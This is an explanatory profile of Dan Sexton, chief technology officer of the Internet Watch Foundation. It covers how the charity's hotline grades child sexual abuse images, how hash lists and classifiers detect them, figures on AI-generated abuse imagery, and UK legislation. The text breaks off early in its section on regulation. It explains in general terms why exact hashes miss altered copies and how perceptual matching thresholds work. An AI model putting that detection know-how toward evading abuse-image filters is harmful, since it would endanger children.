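# Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation

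## Who is Dan Sexton, and what does he do at the Internet Watch Foundation?

Dan Sexton is the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse on the internet and has them removed. He joined in February 2021. His teams run the charity's computer systems and write its software. He also speaks for the charity on technical questions, so journalists quote him on AI-generated abuse imagery, encrypted messaging and the regulation of online services.

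In a recent example, the Guardian reported on 3 July 2026 that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the National Crime Agency were advising parents not to display photographs of their children publicly. The IWF carried part of the story as *UK parents warned over posting images of children amid AI sexual abuse* (2026). Bridgehead Communications' *chief technology officer at the IWF*, an index of British press quotations, records the comment by the IWF's technology chief that he would be very cautious about posting such pictures "because there is no protection".

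### The charity

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began work in 1996 and became a registered charity in 2006. Its registered office is at Histon, just outside Cambridge, according to its *Trustees' Report* for the year to March 2024. It deals with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos that show the sexual abuse of children, including realistic AI-generated ones that are criminal under UK law. The charity avoids the older phrase "child pornography" because a child cannot consent to their own abuse, according to the *Chief Technical Officer Role Brief* it issued to candidates in late 2020.

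Most of the daily work falls to the hotline, the team that finds CSAM and has it removed. Members of the public can report material anonymously, and the hotline can also search for it. A trained analyst then assesses whether the material is criminal. In 2025 the hotline assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained CSAM or led to it, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. In 2019, before Sexton arrived, it processed 260,426 reports.

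Handling these images is ordinarily a crime. The Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits taking or making an indecent photograph of a child, so a charity that keeps copies to recognise them later needs legal protection. The IWF has it through a *Memorandum of Understanding* between the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs on section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The agreement is meant to reassure people who work on communications networks and services that they are protected when they act against the creation and distribution of abuse images. Few organisations have permission to store and copy the material. Sexton has called this permission "a massive responsibility", and it is why security takes up so much of his job.

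The IWF's money comes largely from its members, companies that pay to join and receive its data and services. It had 155 members in 2020, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and 200 by March 2024. The Charity Commission's *INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION* entry does not list membership fees separately, but it gives a fair idea of the proportions. In the year to March 2024, the charity took in £6.95 million, of which £6.27 million was listed under charitable activities and £444,010 under donations and legacies. The total included one government grant of £370,000.

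The industry also helps run the charity. In 2020, three of the eleven seats on the board of trustees were for industry trustees elected by the members' council, while the chair and six others were independent. These ties are relevant when weighing what Sexton says about technology companies, since some of the firms he talks about help fund the charity that employs him.

### From the helpdesk to Cambridge

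Sexton came to the field from general IT. Towards the end of his first year at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), he told Tech Monitor, a technology news site, that he had started on a helpdesk "20-something years ago". He then worked for local authorities, in universities and in commercial software development. *Dan Sexton*, the IWF's staff profile, gives the same outline but no dates or employers before his last post prior to joining the charity. In that post, he was head of information and computing services at the University of Cambridge's Department of Engineering, which the IWF describes as one of the largest engineering departments in the world. He has a degree in media, culture and society and a master's in computer science.

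The IWF told candidates for the job he moved to that the chief technical officer, as it then called the post, would have to view illegal images. Applications closed on 22 November 2020, and the charity scheduled three rounds of interviews, the last two in December. The last was a personal interview with the deputy chief executive and one of the charity's counselling team, on subjects such as childhood, beliefs and the emotional support a candidate could draw on. Everyone who will see illegal images at the IWF has such an interview. The successful candidate also needed Developed Vetting, which the charity described as the top level of security clearance.

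Sexton told Tech Monitor that at Cambridge he had felt he was contributing to society, but that an IT department did so indirectly, by supporting the people who taught and did research. At the IWF, he could see how his team's work affected vulnerable people. He has since made the same point in the IWF's *Tech R&D*, where he calls the charity "a unique place to work as a technologist" because each improvement to a system directly affects the internet.

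The second account is about technology itself. In *Approaching the IETF*, an article about his 2023 visit to a meeting of the engineers who write internet standards, Sexton wrote that he had worked in technology for his whole career, but became "properly aware" only when he joined the IWF that technical progress can have unintended bad consequences, including for children's safety. Many of his readers were network engineers, and he wanted them to reconsider some of their own assumptions, so admitting that he had once overlooked the same thing helped his argument. That is no reason to doubt the admission, which fits the career he describes, in which nothing before 2021 had to do with child protection.

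### The job

In the Tech Monitor interview, Sexton divided his work into internal IT infrastructure, software development, and technical advice to people inside and outside the charity.

Three people looked after the infrastructure at that time. Many organisations were then renting infrastructure from cloud providers, but Sexton said the IWF could not do this for its most sensitive data. It kept the images on its own premises, on a secure network cut off from other networks (an "air gap"). The charity also worked closely with the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database, so it had to match the government's practices for storing and processing such material. This limitation does not apply to less sensitive systems, and the IWF describes his team's systems on its staff page as running both in the office and in the cloud.

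The software development team had four people, and Sexton was recruiting more. He preferred employing developers to using the tools that other hotlines and police forces already had, because staff developers could change a program quickly when the analysts' work changed or the charity wanted to record something new about the images. Some of his technical staff were former analysts, which he valued because they knew what the analysts needed. His head of software also wanted to let analysts build simple tools of their own. The products the IWF now credits to Sexton's leadership include IntelliGrade, the program in which analysts assess and label images, and Report Remove, through which young people can report sexual images of themselves.

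Sexton advises the senior leadership team, the board, and what he called external partners in government and industry. He told Tech Monitor that this advisory work had been one of the most enjoyable parts of the job.

Sexton has a fourth duty that he left out of that list, though it was in the 2020 job description and is on the staff page now. He is responsible for the compliance and quality assurance team, which checks that the charity's datasets meet its standards. This work is important because companies feed the IWF's data into systems that block and remove files automatically, so a mistake in the data can be repeated wherever a company uses it, without anyone looking at the image again.

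Chris Hughes, who sits on the executive team with Sexton, runs the hotline as its director. When Sexton describes what analysts are finding, he is therefore passing on colleagues' work, though his own staff build the tools the analysts use and check the data they produce. He can speak with first-hand authority about what the systems can detect, how fast they can detect it, and what it takes to keep them secure.

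The charity has grown from 45 staff when it advertised his post to 72 in March 2024. Income rose from £4.53 million in the year to March 2021 to £7.05 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION*. Spending rose faster, from £3.69 million to £7.17 million, slightly exceeding income in the final year. These are small sums for an organisation whose data some of the world's largest companies rely on. Part of the development budget comes from Nominet, which manages .uk domain names and gives the IWF money specifically for new technical projects.

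### A technical voice among policy people

Public speaking was part of the job from the start. The charity wanted someone who could give expert advice "in a plain-English way", front media interviews, speak at conferences and act as an ambassador for its mission. When Sexton arrived, he found that few others in the field could speak about the technical side. Many people working on online child protection were "very policy-focused", he told Tech Monitor, and they welcomed someone with some technical experience.

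Much of the argument over online abuse is about what software can be made to do. For example, whether a messaging company can stop known abuse images without reading its customers' messages is partly a question of ethics and law, but answering it also requires knowing where on a phone or network a check could take place and what information would leave the device. Campaigners who don't know this have to take the word of an engineer, who often works for the company in question. Sexton could answer such technical questions on the IWF's behalf.

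Most participants in the standards work, by contrast, were technical. Sexton noticed that few came from civil society or government, so he attended as the child-safety representative who also understood the protocols.

He writes for the charity as well as speaking for it. *Harnessing innovative tech to advance our mission*, his piece in the Internet Watch Foundation's 2022 annual report, describes what his team had built for the hotline and which outside projects it had supported. In the following year's report he wrote about the challenges of AI. He does both as an officer of an organisation with a cause. His technical background gives his explanations of how a system works more weight than a general spokesman's would have, but readers should treat him as an advocate when he discusses what the law should require.

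### The leadership, and a new post above the technical teams

Sexton has worked under three chief executives. Susie Hargreaves, who had led the IWF since 2011, was in charge when it recruited him. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Susie Hargreaves OBE to leave IWF after 13 years' 'distinguished service'* (2024) announced her departure in July 2024. Derek Ray-Hill became interim chief executive that September, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Appoints Interim CEO* (2024). The charity then chose Kerry Smith as permanent chief executive. She was a human rights lawyer running the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for survivors of trafficking and torture. Smith was due to start in June 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF appoints Kerry Smith as new CEO* (2025), but took up the post on 18 August, by her own account in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Trustees'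 Annual Report & Accounts* for 2024–25.

The executive team has been small under Smith. The Internet Watch Foundation's undated *Our Executive Team* page lists four people: Smith, Hughes, communications director Emma Hardy, and Sexton as chief technology officer. In November 2026 the charity announced that it was adding a new executive role.

On 10 November the Internet Watch Foundation announced in a blog post that it was hiring a chief technology and product officer, to bring product and technology leadership together in one executive role. The advert, *Chief Technology & Product Officer*, describes the role as new. The officer will report to the chief executive, lead the head of IT, the head of software and their teams, and set the strategy, budget and development plans for products and technology. The officer will also be responsible for information security, the classification and data-sharing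 platforms, the adoption of AI, partnerships with members and police, and technical advice on policy. The charity was reviewing applications as they arrived and warned that it might close the vacancy before 29 November.

Sexton already does much of this work. But in the advert, the IWF does not mention him or say whether the new post will replace that of chief technology officer or exist alongside it. No public statement found by early December 2026 settles this, or shows whether he applied or whether the charity has appointed anyone.

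## How does the technology he oversees find, identify and block abuse images?

Most of the software that Sexton's teams write and run serves the hotline, and the easiest way to understand it is to follow one image through it. Suppose someone finds what seems to be a picture of child abuse on a website and sends the page's address to the IWF.

### From a report to a graded image

One of the hotline's 17 analysts opens the page and decides whether the picture breaks UK law. Analysts could act on only 15% of the 153,485 reports that the public, the police, companies and other outside bodies sent in 2025, according to the IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From*. In the other reports, some pages had disappeared before an analyst reached them, others had already been reported, and many showed adult performers styled to look younger.

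Most reports to the hotline come from its analysts' own searches, which the IWF has had permission to carry out since 2014. In 2025 these searches produced 287,273 reports, or 64% of the total, and analysts acted on all but 121 of them. They act on a smaller share of reports from the public, but this is little evidence of poor judgement, because an analyst files a report after finding abuse material on a page, while a member of the public can only pass on a suspicion.

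Other images come from children themselves through Report Remove, which the IWF and the NSPCC's Childline service launched in June 2021. Children can report real or faked pictures, and Childline offers them support. Report Remove received 1,894 reports in 2025, 66% more than the year before, and analysts acted on 1,175 of them. Some reports are about pictures in private or encrypted chats, which the IWF cannot access. In other cases, analysts cannot tell by looking that the person is under 18.

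The IWF has published two totals for the reports it confirmed in 2025. In January it gave 312,030, in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). Its later annual report gives 311,610. Neither publication explains the difference of 420, but the most likely cause is drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. UK law treats these separately as "prohibited" images, and the annual report leaves its 439 reports of them out of the main total. The 2024 figures fit this explanation too. The January total for that year was 457 higher than the one in the IWF's *Reports assessment*, and its *Non-photographic child sexual abuse* counts 460 such pages. By either total, confirmed reports rose by 7% in 2025. Both totals count reports rather than images. A report is one web address or one child's submission, and a single address can hold thousands of pictures,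 as the IWF's *Types of Reports* explains.

Once an analyst has confirmed the image, one of 14 assessors uses IntelliGrade to grade its severity from A, the worst, to C, following the sentencing guidelines, and to record the child's age and sex and the kind of activity shown. IntelliGrade then creates the hash automatically, according to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*. These descriptions are compatible with the legal categories of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so companies in all five countries can use the same data.

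Until recently, assessors described only the youngest child in a picture, because recording every child could have delayed its removal, according to Nominet's *New tech enables thousands of additional child victims to be counted*. In 2023 the IWF began counting the images that showed more than one child and found that 10% did, according to Safe Online's *Data collection*. With money from Nominet, it then changed IntelliGrade so that assessors could record the age, sex and skin tone of every child. They recorded 370,001 children in 2025, including 39,203 whom the old method would have missed. Sexton said in Tech for Good's *New technology powers the fight against child abuse images* that, to his knowledge, no other organisation could do this for still images. The change improves the IWF's knowledge of victims more than its ability to block images, because a hash works equally well however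 many children the assessor has described. For videos, assessors record only the severity and a few trend markers, partly to limit how much they have to watch.

### Removing the page, and blocking it until then

Meanwhile, the IWF tries to get the page taken down. It sent 163 notices to British hosts in 2025, and they removed 88% of the material within 24 hours, in one case within a minute, according to the IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report*. But only 951 of the 310,437 addresses that analysts acted on were hosted in Britain. Bulgaria hosted 28%, the United States 16% and the Netherlands 11%. The IWF depends on local companies and authorities to remove material hosted abroad, and some of them are slow.

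While the page stays up, the IWF puts its address on the URL List, a blocking list it updates twice a day. Internet providers, mobile networks and other companies that take the list can stop their customers from opening the page. The list covered 260,699 addresses in 2025.

Blocking an address leaves the picture on the server, where anyone whose provider does not use the list can still see it. Someone can also post it again at an address that the IWF has not yet seen. To stop the picture itself, a company has to recognise it when someone tries to upload it.

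### Recognising the image when it comes back

In evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 9 September 2025, published as *Online Safety Act* (2025), Sexton described how companies use hashes to detect known abuse images. When a user uploads a file, the company's software turns it into a number, called a hash, and looks for that number in the database. A match identifies the file as a known abuse image without anyone having to look at it again. In *Separating fact from fiction on the technology*, Sexton complains of a myth that abuse detection depends on unprecedented techniques, when the internet already relies on hashing.

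A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies. For example, a photograph of a dog might have a hash that begins with 7c1e. If someone changes the shade of one pixel, the new hash might begin with b940 and bear no resemblance to the old one. The hashes no longer match, although a person would see the same dog.

Sexton told the Lords that each number on the Hash List relates to a unique image or video, but the IWF counts a copy with one altered pixel as a different image with its own hash. Three million hashes therefore represent three million different files, some of which may be near-copies of each other.

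A perceptual hash avoids the problem by describing roughly what the picture looks like. In a simple version, the program shrinks the dog photograph to an eight-by-eight grid and writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others, which gives a string of 64 bits. If someone brightens one corner of the photograph and saves it at lower quality, 4 of the 64 bits might change. A system with a threshold of 10 accepts up to 10 differences, so it would still match the two pictures.

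A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Two random strings of 64 bits differ in 32 places on average, and the chance that they differ in 10 or fewer is about one in 100 million. Because a company compares every upload with some three million hashes, about 3 in every 100 uploads would match one by accident. The true rate would be different because real photographs are not random strings, but a working system needs longer hashes or a stricter threshold than this toy version.

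Sexton also mentioned "descriptor-based" tools, which look for similar shapes, colours and patterns. All these methods start from a picture that somebody has already identified.

### Getting the hashes to companies

By the end of 2025 the Hash List held 3,224,085 hashes, including 175,011 of videos, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF gives two figures for the hashes it added that year, 317,101 and 333,933. It also adds hashes of AI-generated abuse images that look like real photographs to the same list, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

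Large companies download the whole list of hashes every day and write their own software to use it. Small ones send their queries to a checking service, because Sexton does not want to give the database to "a new start-up with one person". He did not list his reasons, but an obvious one is that a leaked list could help offenders work out which files companies can recognise.

In April 2025, the IWF (2025) also introduced Image Intercept, a free tool for small platforms. In its pilot, the tool scanned 12,607,541 items and matched 16,339 of them, about one in 770, to known abuse material.

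A second advantage of the checking service is that the IWF can see each query. If a small company says it checks uploads but has never sent a query, the IWF knows the claim is false. It has no such evidence about the large companies, which download the list. "All we see is that they downloaded today", Sexton told the Communications and Digital Committee. A company could use the list only on its public photo pages without the IWF knowing. Sexton said Australia's online safety regulator had helped by publishing reports on where the larger platforms do and do not use such data.

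Sexton told the committee that more than 200 members took IWF data to detect abuse material. He did not mention that this figure covers IWF data in general and overstates the reach of its hashes. The charity had 228 members at the end of 2025, but it records only 54 as subscribers to the Hash List that year. The rest may use its other services, such as the URL List. Fifty-four companies could still cover a very large number of users if the biggest platforms are among them.

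Ofcom's first codes on illegal content under the Online Safety Act came into force in March 2025 and required services to use hash matching for the first time, according to the IWF's *Highlights of the year*. Ofcom has also required more sites to guard against abuse images, a change the IWF worked on with the regulator.

A wider duty should bring in companies that have never checked uploads, but someone still has to find out whether they comply. Sexton called this the problem of proving a negative. A regulator cannot test a company's system by uploading abuse images, and Sexton feared that a company might promise its system was running when it had never worked, and that nobody would find out for two years.

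### Images that nobody has assessed

Companies use classifiers to find new pictures, which hash matching cannot detect. A classifier learns from examples to estimate how likely an unfamiliar image is to be CSAM. It can flag a picture on the day someone makes it, long before an analyst could find it, but it will also flag innocent ones.

Suppose 100 of a million uploaded images are abusive, and a classifier judges 99% of both abusive and innocent images correctly. It would catch 99 of the abusive images, but it would also flag 1% of the 999,900 innocent ones, or 9,999 images, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. If the company acted on every flag, it would accuse thousands of people of a serious crime for sharing ordinary photographs.

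This is why Sexton puts a human moderator at the end of the process. People have already judged a known image before its hash goes on the list, but somebody at the company has to judge an image that a classifier flags.

Even trained people find some of these judgements hard. In 2025 the IWF's assessors reviewed more than 600,000 images and videos from the Home Office's Child Abuse Image Database. In a significant proportion of cases, they found that the material did not meet the criminal threshold or could not be completely confident that the person shown was a child. Police intelligence about identified victims helps, particularly with older teenagers, but a classifier that analyses only the picture does not have that information.

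### What Sexton inherited, and what came later

Most of this work began before Sexton arrived. The IWF was already searching for material in 2014 and hashing it in 2015, six years before he joined. Report Remove opened four months after he joined, so at least some of its planning must have come before him.

The Internet Watch Foundation credits his leadership with the creation of IntelliGrade, but work on the software may have begun before he joined in 2021. The team of assessors started that year, funded first by the American child-protection organisation Thorn and later by the Home Office. Image Intercept and the recording of every child both began after he joined.

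He also has to keep a store of illegal images secure while sending data derived from it around the world. He can use cloud systems to send the data without moving the images off the isolated network he described in his first year, because a checking service, which has to be reachable over the internet, needs only the hashes.

### Who decides what to block?

In December 2008, long before Sexton's time, the IWF put a Wikipedia article about a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions on its URL List. The article showed the album's original cover, a photograph of a naked girl. Several of the largest British internet providers used the list, so their customers lost access to the article's text as well as the picture. The providers also sent Wikipedia traffic through a few filtering servers, which made huge numbers of people look like a handful of users to Wikipedia. Many of them could no longer edit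 without an account.

Wikipedia objected, and the IWF reviewed its decision. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but took the page off the list after four days because the picture was so old and so widely available. Critics worry about cases like this, in which a private charity, partly run by people from the industry, decided without a court order what much of the country could read. A hash would have been more precise, since it can block the picture without blocking the article, but somebody at the IWF would still have had to decide that the picture belonged on the list.

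Sexton accepts that the public needs reasons to trust such decisions. He told the Lords that these systems "should not be black boxes where an organisation decides" what belongs on the internet. His answer is a recorded assessment, in which several people (he did not say how many) vote on an image and write down what it shows as well as whether it is illegal. A reviewer can then compare the description with the picture and see where a colleague went wrong. Five quality assurance staff do this kind of checking, and the IWF deliberately has them report to Sexton, while the rest of the hotline reports to a different director.

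These safeguards protect against careless mistakes but are weaker against a mistake the whole organisation shares, because the checkers work for the same charity and outsiders cannot lawfully browse the images to judge for themselves.

The question has become harder since he gave that evidence, in which he described action against child abuse material as "black and white" compared with the disputes over other kinds of content. A month later, in October 2025, the IWF began grading "exploitative" images that do not meet the criminal threshold. Its staff put more than 72,000 images in this category in just over two months. About half were borderline sexualised pictures of children. The category also covers lawful pictures of known victims, and pictures of people who are probably under 18 but whose age nobody can confirm.

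The IWF uses the category internally for now but intends to share the data with companies so they can block the images. There is a good case for this when a lawful picture comes from the same series as images of a child's abuse. But if the charity shares the data, it could no longer answer its critics by saying it only applies the criminal law.

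## What has he said about AI-generated abuse imagery, and what do the figures show?

The IWF's analysts found their first AI-generated abuse images in the spring of 2023, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). By that autumn, Sexton was warning about them in the press. Hash matching cannot catch a newly generated picture, so he has mostly argued publicly for preventing people from making the pictures at all.

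### What he said from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Sexton told the Guardian he believed that most of the AI-generated abuse imagery the analysts were finding came from image models that anyone can download for free, which made the problem much harder to fix. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can refuse requests and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but when someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, no company sees the requests and the user can change how the model behaves.

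A month later the IWF published its first study of the subject, which The Guardian's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’* (2023) reported. "This is happening right now", Sexton told the Associated Press. The agency's story added two concerns to the one about downloaded models: that offenders wanted new pictures of children abused years before, and that police might lose time trying to rescue children who did not exist.

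Sexton was more hopeful in *Our CTO*, his essay for the charity's 2023 annual report. He wrote that arguably no technology could affect the IWF's work as much as AI, and he called the speed of its development "staggering". But he also reported positive discussions with government and industry about building safeguards into AI products. He looked forward to a time when every regulated platform would block the images his colleagues had hashed, including AI-generated ones, though this would not affect a new image on its creator's computer.

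On 27 March 2025, Sexton gave evidence to the MPs examining the Crime and Policing Bill, in a half-hour session shared with a director of the charity Action for Children (UK Parliament, *Further to consider the Bill*, 2025). He told the committee that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain, but that people could freely share models designed to make them and guides to using those models. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI giving offenders ‘DIY child sexual abuse’ tool* (2025) quotes him describing the two together as a "DIY child sexual abuse generation tool".

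Sexton argues that safeguards on a company's servers cannot control a model on a private computer, that people use such models to make new images of real victims, and that realistic fakes make it harder to find children who need help. He concludes that developers must prevent the misuse before they release a model, and that the law must cover the models as well as the pictures.

The point about private computers is a fact about software, and the IWF has documented the repeated depiction of victims. The effect on investigators is harder to measure. *Harm without limits* (2026), the IWF's third study of the subject, gives some indirect support, reporting that analysts can sometimes tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never happened. A police officer who doesn't know the child wouldn't have that clue. This shows that confusion is possible, but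 not how many hours police have lost to it.

### Does an artificial image have a victim?

Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, asked Sexton at the March hearing how the images affected real children. He replied that it was "not a victimless crime", because offenders collect pictures of a particular victim and can now make more of them, sometimes many years after the abuse. In one instance the IWF had found 128 models, each trained on a different victim and intended to produce new images of that person.

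He was answering the common objection that a picture of an event that never happened harms nobody. American law treats entirely AI-generated images differently from those of real children. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, prosecutors can use federal child abuse imagery laws against AI material that depicts a real child, but have to rely on obscenity law when the picture is entirely AI-generated. One US district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such material, but not its production.

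The 128 models are good evidence against the objection as people usually put it. Each corresponds to a living person, perhaps an adult by now, whose abuse somebody is using to make more pictures. But we can't use the number to work out what share of AI-generated images depict a real child, or as a baseline for measuring growth. In December 2025 the IWF found 202 models on a single dark web forum, but that collection also included models of child actors and other well-known children, and some that did not depict any particular child.

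The case for harm needs other grounds when the child is wholly invented. The IWF points out that people often train models on photographs of real abuse, so those victims' images contribute to the result even when nobody could recognise them. It also argues that the pictures strengthen sexual interest in children and increase the risk that a viewer will abuse a child in person. *Harm without limits* draws mainly on the charity's internal expertise, which is much better evidence about the imagery than about its effects on viewers, because the hotline's analysts see the pictures but not what viewers later do.

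Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) examined the same question in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material — What's the Harm?*, which the IWF cites. They argue that synthetic material may draw new people into offending, and reject the idea that it might reduce harm by replacing real material. Their support is not entirely independent of the IWF, since Portnoff works for Thorn, the first funder of the IWF's assessors.

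British law does not wait for an answer. It treats a realistic AI-generated image as a photograph, whoever it depicts.

### What the IWF has counted

For the October 2023 study behind the "overwhelm" headline, analysts examined a single dark web forum over one month and found 20,254 AI-generated images. They selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of these illegal, 2,562 as realistic images and 416 as prohibited non-photographic ones. Because the analysts chose a forum where offenders gathered, the figures do not show how common such images were elsewhere.

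Since then the charity has published yearly figures, which are easy to misread because it counts different things in different announcements. The table covers only realistic material.

| Confirmed AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 | – |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | – |

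Most of these numbers come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which gives a two-year total of 15,036 images and videos. Subtracting the 2025 figure from that total, and then the 13 videos, gives the 2024 totals in the table.

The 2025 figures are consistent, since 4,586 images and 3,443 videos add up to 8,029. The charity had announced 3,440 videos in January 2026, three fewer than its later count, and news stories still repeat the earlier number. A larger discrepancy appeared in October, when Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported the IWF's half-year figure of 6,310 images compared with 4,512 for all of 2025. The 2025 figure is 74 lower than the one in the annual report. The reason for the difference is unclear, but using 4,586 only lowers the increase from 40% to 38%.

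The IWF said that criminal AI content rose by 14% in 2025. That is true of the total, but the headlines left out that the number of still images fell by about a third, which an increase in videos more than offset. The charity's analysts say they have seen makers move from still images to video since several freely available video models came out in 2025, though the IWF does not record this systematically. The fall also makes 2025 a low baseline for judging 2026. In the first six months of 2026, the hotline found more AI-generated still images than in all of 2025, but about 10% fewer than in all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be far above both.

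The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which is a real and large increase. The charity's figure of a 26,385% increase is not very useful, because percentage increases can look enormous when the starting number is as small as 13.

AI-generated videos were also more severe than other criminal videos. In 2025 the IWF put 65% of them in Category A, compared with 43% of the others, and concluded that people are using AI to create more violent content. The IWF found that AI-generated still images were more likely than other criminal images to fall into Category A (23% against 15%), but also more likely to fall into the least severe category (64% against 50%).

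### Why the counts are not estimates of prevalence

All these figures count only what analysts found, recognised as AI-generated and judged criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation says its video total depends partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. If analysts spend an extra week on a site full of AI videos, the total goes up even if nobody has made more.

A single find can also be very large. Each report that contained realistic AI material led on average to 36 images and videos in 2024, but only 16 in 2025. That is why the number of reports rose by 154% while the number of images and videos rose by 14%. The number of reports is the better measure of whether the material is turning up in more places.

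Other limits make the counts too low. Analysts cannot go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces, and the charity calls what it finds "a partial view", according to Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026). Analysts label an item as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if its maker has left information about how AI was used. Some AI-generated pictures must by now be counted as ordinary photographs in the IWF's statistics, and the hotline will miscount more of them as the models improve and the mistakes disappear.

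Two years after the warning that AI-generated abuse images threatened to overwhelm the internet, they were still a small share of the images the IWF's hotline confirmed as criminal. In 2025 they made up 4,586 of 449,298, or 1%. If the hotline confirmed images at the same overall rate in the first half of 2026, the share would have been a little under 3%. *Harm without limits* acknowledges that the proportion is still comparatively small.

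Sexton's statement to the Associated Press was about harm already taking place, and the evidence supports it. As for the forecast of a flood, video went from almost nothing to thousands of items within a year. Fortune's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* reports that researchers who have followed the problem for years were not surprised by that rise. Their view is useful as expert opinion, but it does not measure how much material exists, and nearly all the counts that journalists and ministers quote come from the IWF. A proper test of the forecast would require sampling the same places in the same way every year, with a reliable method of telling synthetic images from photographs, which is getting harder to find.

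### Children's reports and the advice to parents

Another set of figures comes from children rather than analysts. Since 2025, young people who use Report Remove have been able to say whether they think a picture of them is a fake. In that year, 397 reports included at least one suspected fake, about a fifth of all reports. There were 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

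"Fake" here means that the child believed the imagery was fake, and it includes pictures that somebody altered with ordinary editing software. Analysts confirmed that 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 ones contained criminal imagery, but not that AI had produced it. The question was also new in 2025, so that year is an unreliable baseline. Even so, these figures are rising too, and they depend much less on where analysts choose to search and more on how many children know about the service and are willing to use it.

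In 2023, Sexton's main example of the danger was offenders using a survivor's old abuse images to make new ones. Now anyone with a photograph online could be a target. In one British case, a gang took pupils' pictures from a school website, used AI to turn them into more than 100 sexual images, and tried to blackmail the school. The National Crime Agency described the case in July 2026, when it and the IWF issued their guidance for parents.

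The guidance suggests that parents share pictures only with a group of close friends, reconsider the permissions they have given to schools and clubs, and ask their children how they feel about having their photographs shared. The Next Web's *UK parents warned against posting children's photos publicly* (2026) adds that parents should check old posts for details such as a school uniform. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, said the charity did not want to stop people from sharing pictures with those they love and trust. Sexton's warning that publicly posted pictures have "no protection" was blunter but consistent with Smith's statement.

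Little else can protect a family photograph at present. A private account means fewer strangers can copy a picture, but it cannot stop a classmate who is already on the friends list. Parents also cannot recall pictures that others have saved.

### The new offences

In February 2025, the government announced the offences Sexton supported. One covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. Another covers possessing a manual on using AI to produce them. Sexton told MPs he hoped the changes would make it possible to have such models and manuals taken down, and would remove doubt about what was legal. He said the IWF had seen people commit acts they might have avoided had they known the law. He gave no figures for this, and clearer law is unlikely to deter determined offenders, but the argument is reasonable for people who are curious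 and unsure what is legal.

The bill moved slowly through Parliament. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said in January 2026 that the government had "introduced a world-leading offence" against such models. The offence was then still a clause in the bill. When the IWF published *Harm without limits* in late March, the bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords, and the charity expected it to become law within weeks.

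By October the press was describing the ban as existing law. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on the Guardian's coverage, reported that Britain prohibited adapting or distributing such models, with up to five years in prison for developing one. It also reported a government representative as saying that the authorities had banned them. This is good evidence that the model offence had passed by then, but the article does not give the date the offence took effect or mention the manuals. An Act can receive royal assent months before all its provisions come into force, so the legal status of the manuals provision in December 2026 remains uncertain.

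Safety testing needed a change in the law because a tester who successfully prompts a model for an abuse image has made an illegal image. The government therefore planned to let designated bodies test models lawfully. By July 2026, The Next Web was reporting that the government had changed the law so that AI companies could check their own systems for this misuse. The IWF has offered to act as an independent auditor. Its legal permissions and expertise suit it well to the role, though it would also gain influence.

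In its 2025 annual report the IWF noted that no law required companies to test AI models before release or to share the results. It wants the government to make such tests compulsory. In March 2026 it published a Savanta poll of 2,204 British adults, in which 78% agreed that companies should have to test for AI-related harms before releasing a product (Internet Watch Foundation, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The poll doesn't show whether testing would work.

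Testing should work best on commercial services, which have become a larger part of the problem since Sexton's first interviews. In 2025 analysts found subscription sites and chatbot services that offered to generate the images. Members of the public had reached some of them through advertisements on ordinary social media. The police or a regulator can pursue the operators of these services. Testing a downloadable model helps only before its release, because the developer cannot retrieve the copies afterwards. People who adapt or keep those copies to make such images can be prosecuted under the new offence only if the police find them.

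## What does he want from platforms and regulators, and why do critics object to scanning encrypted messages?

On 9 September 2025, Sexton explained hash matching to the House of Lords and gave peers his view of the new regulation. Ofcom was then consulting on extra measures for its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. Two academic lawyers, Bernard Keenan of University College London and Beatriz Kira of the University of Sussex, gave evidence alongside him.

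### Advice to the regulator

Sexton told the Communications and Digital Committee that large companies should publish regular transparency reports, because the IWF cannot see where they use its data. Keenan and Kira agreed that the reports were important. Kira also pointed to a new legal provision that, once in force, will make platforms give researchers access to their data.

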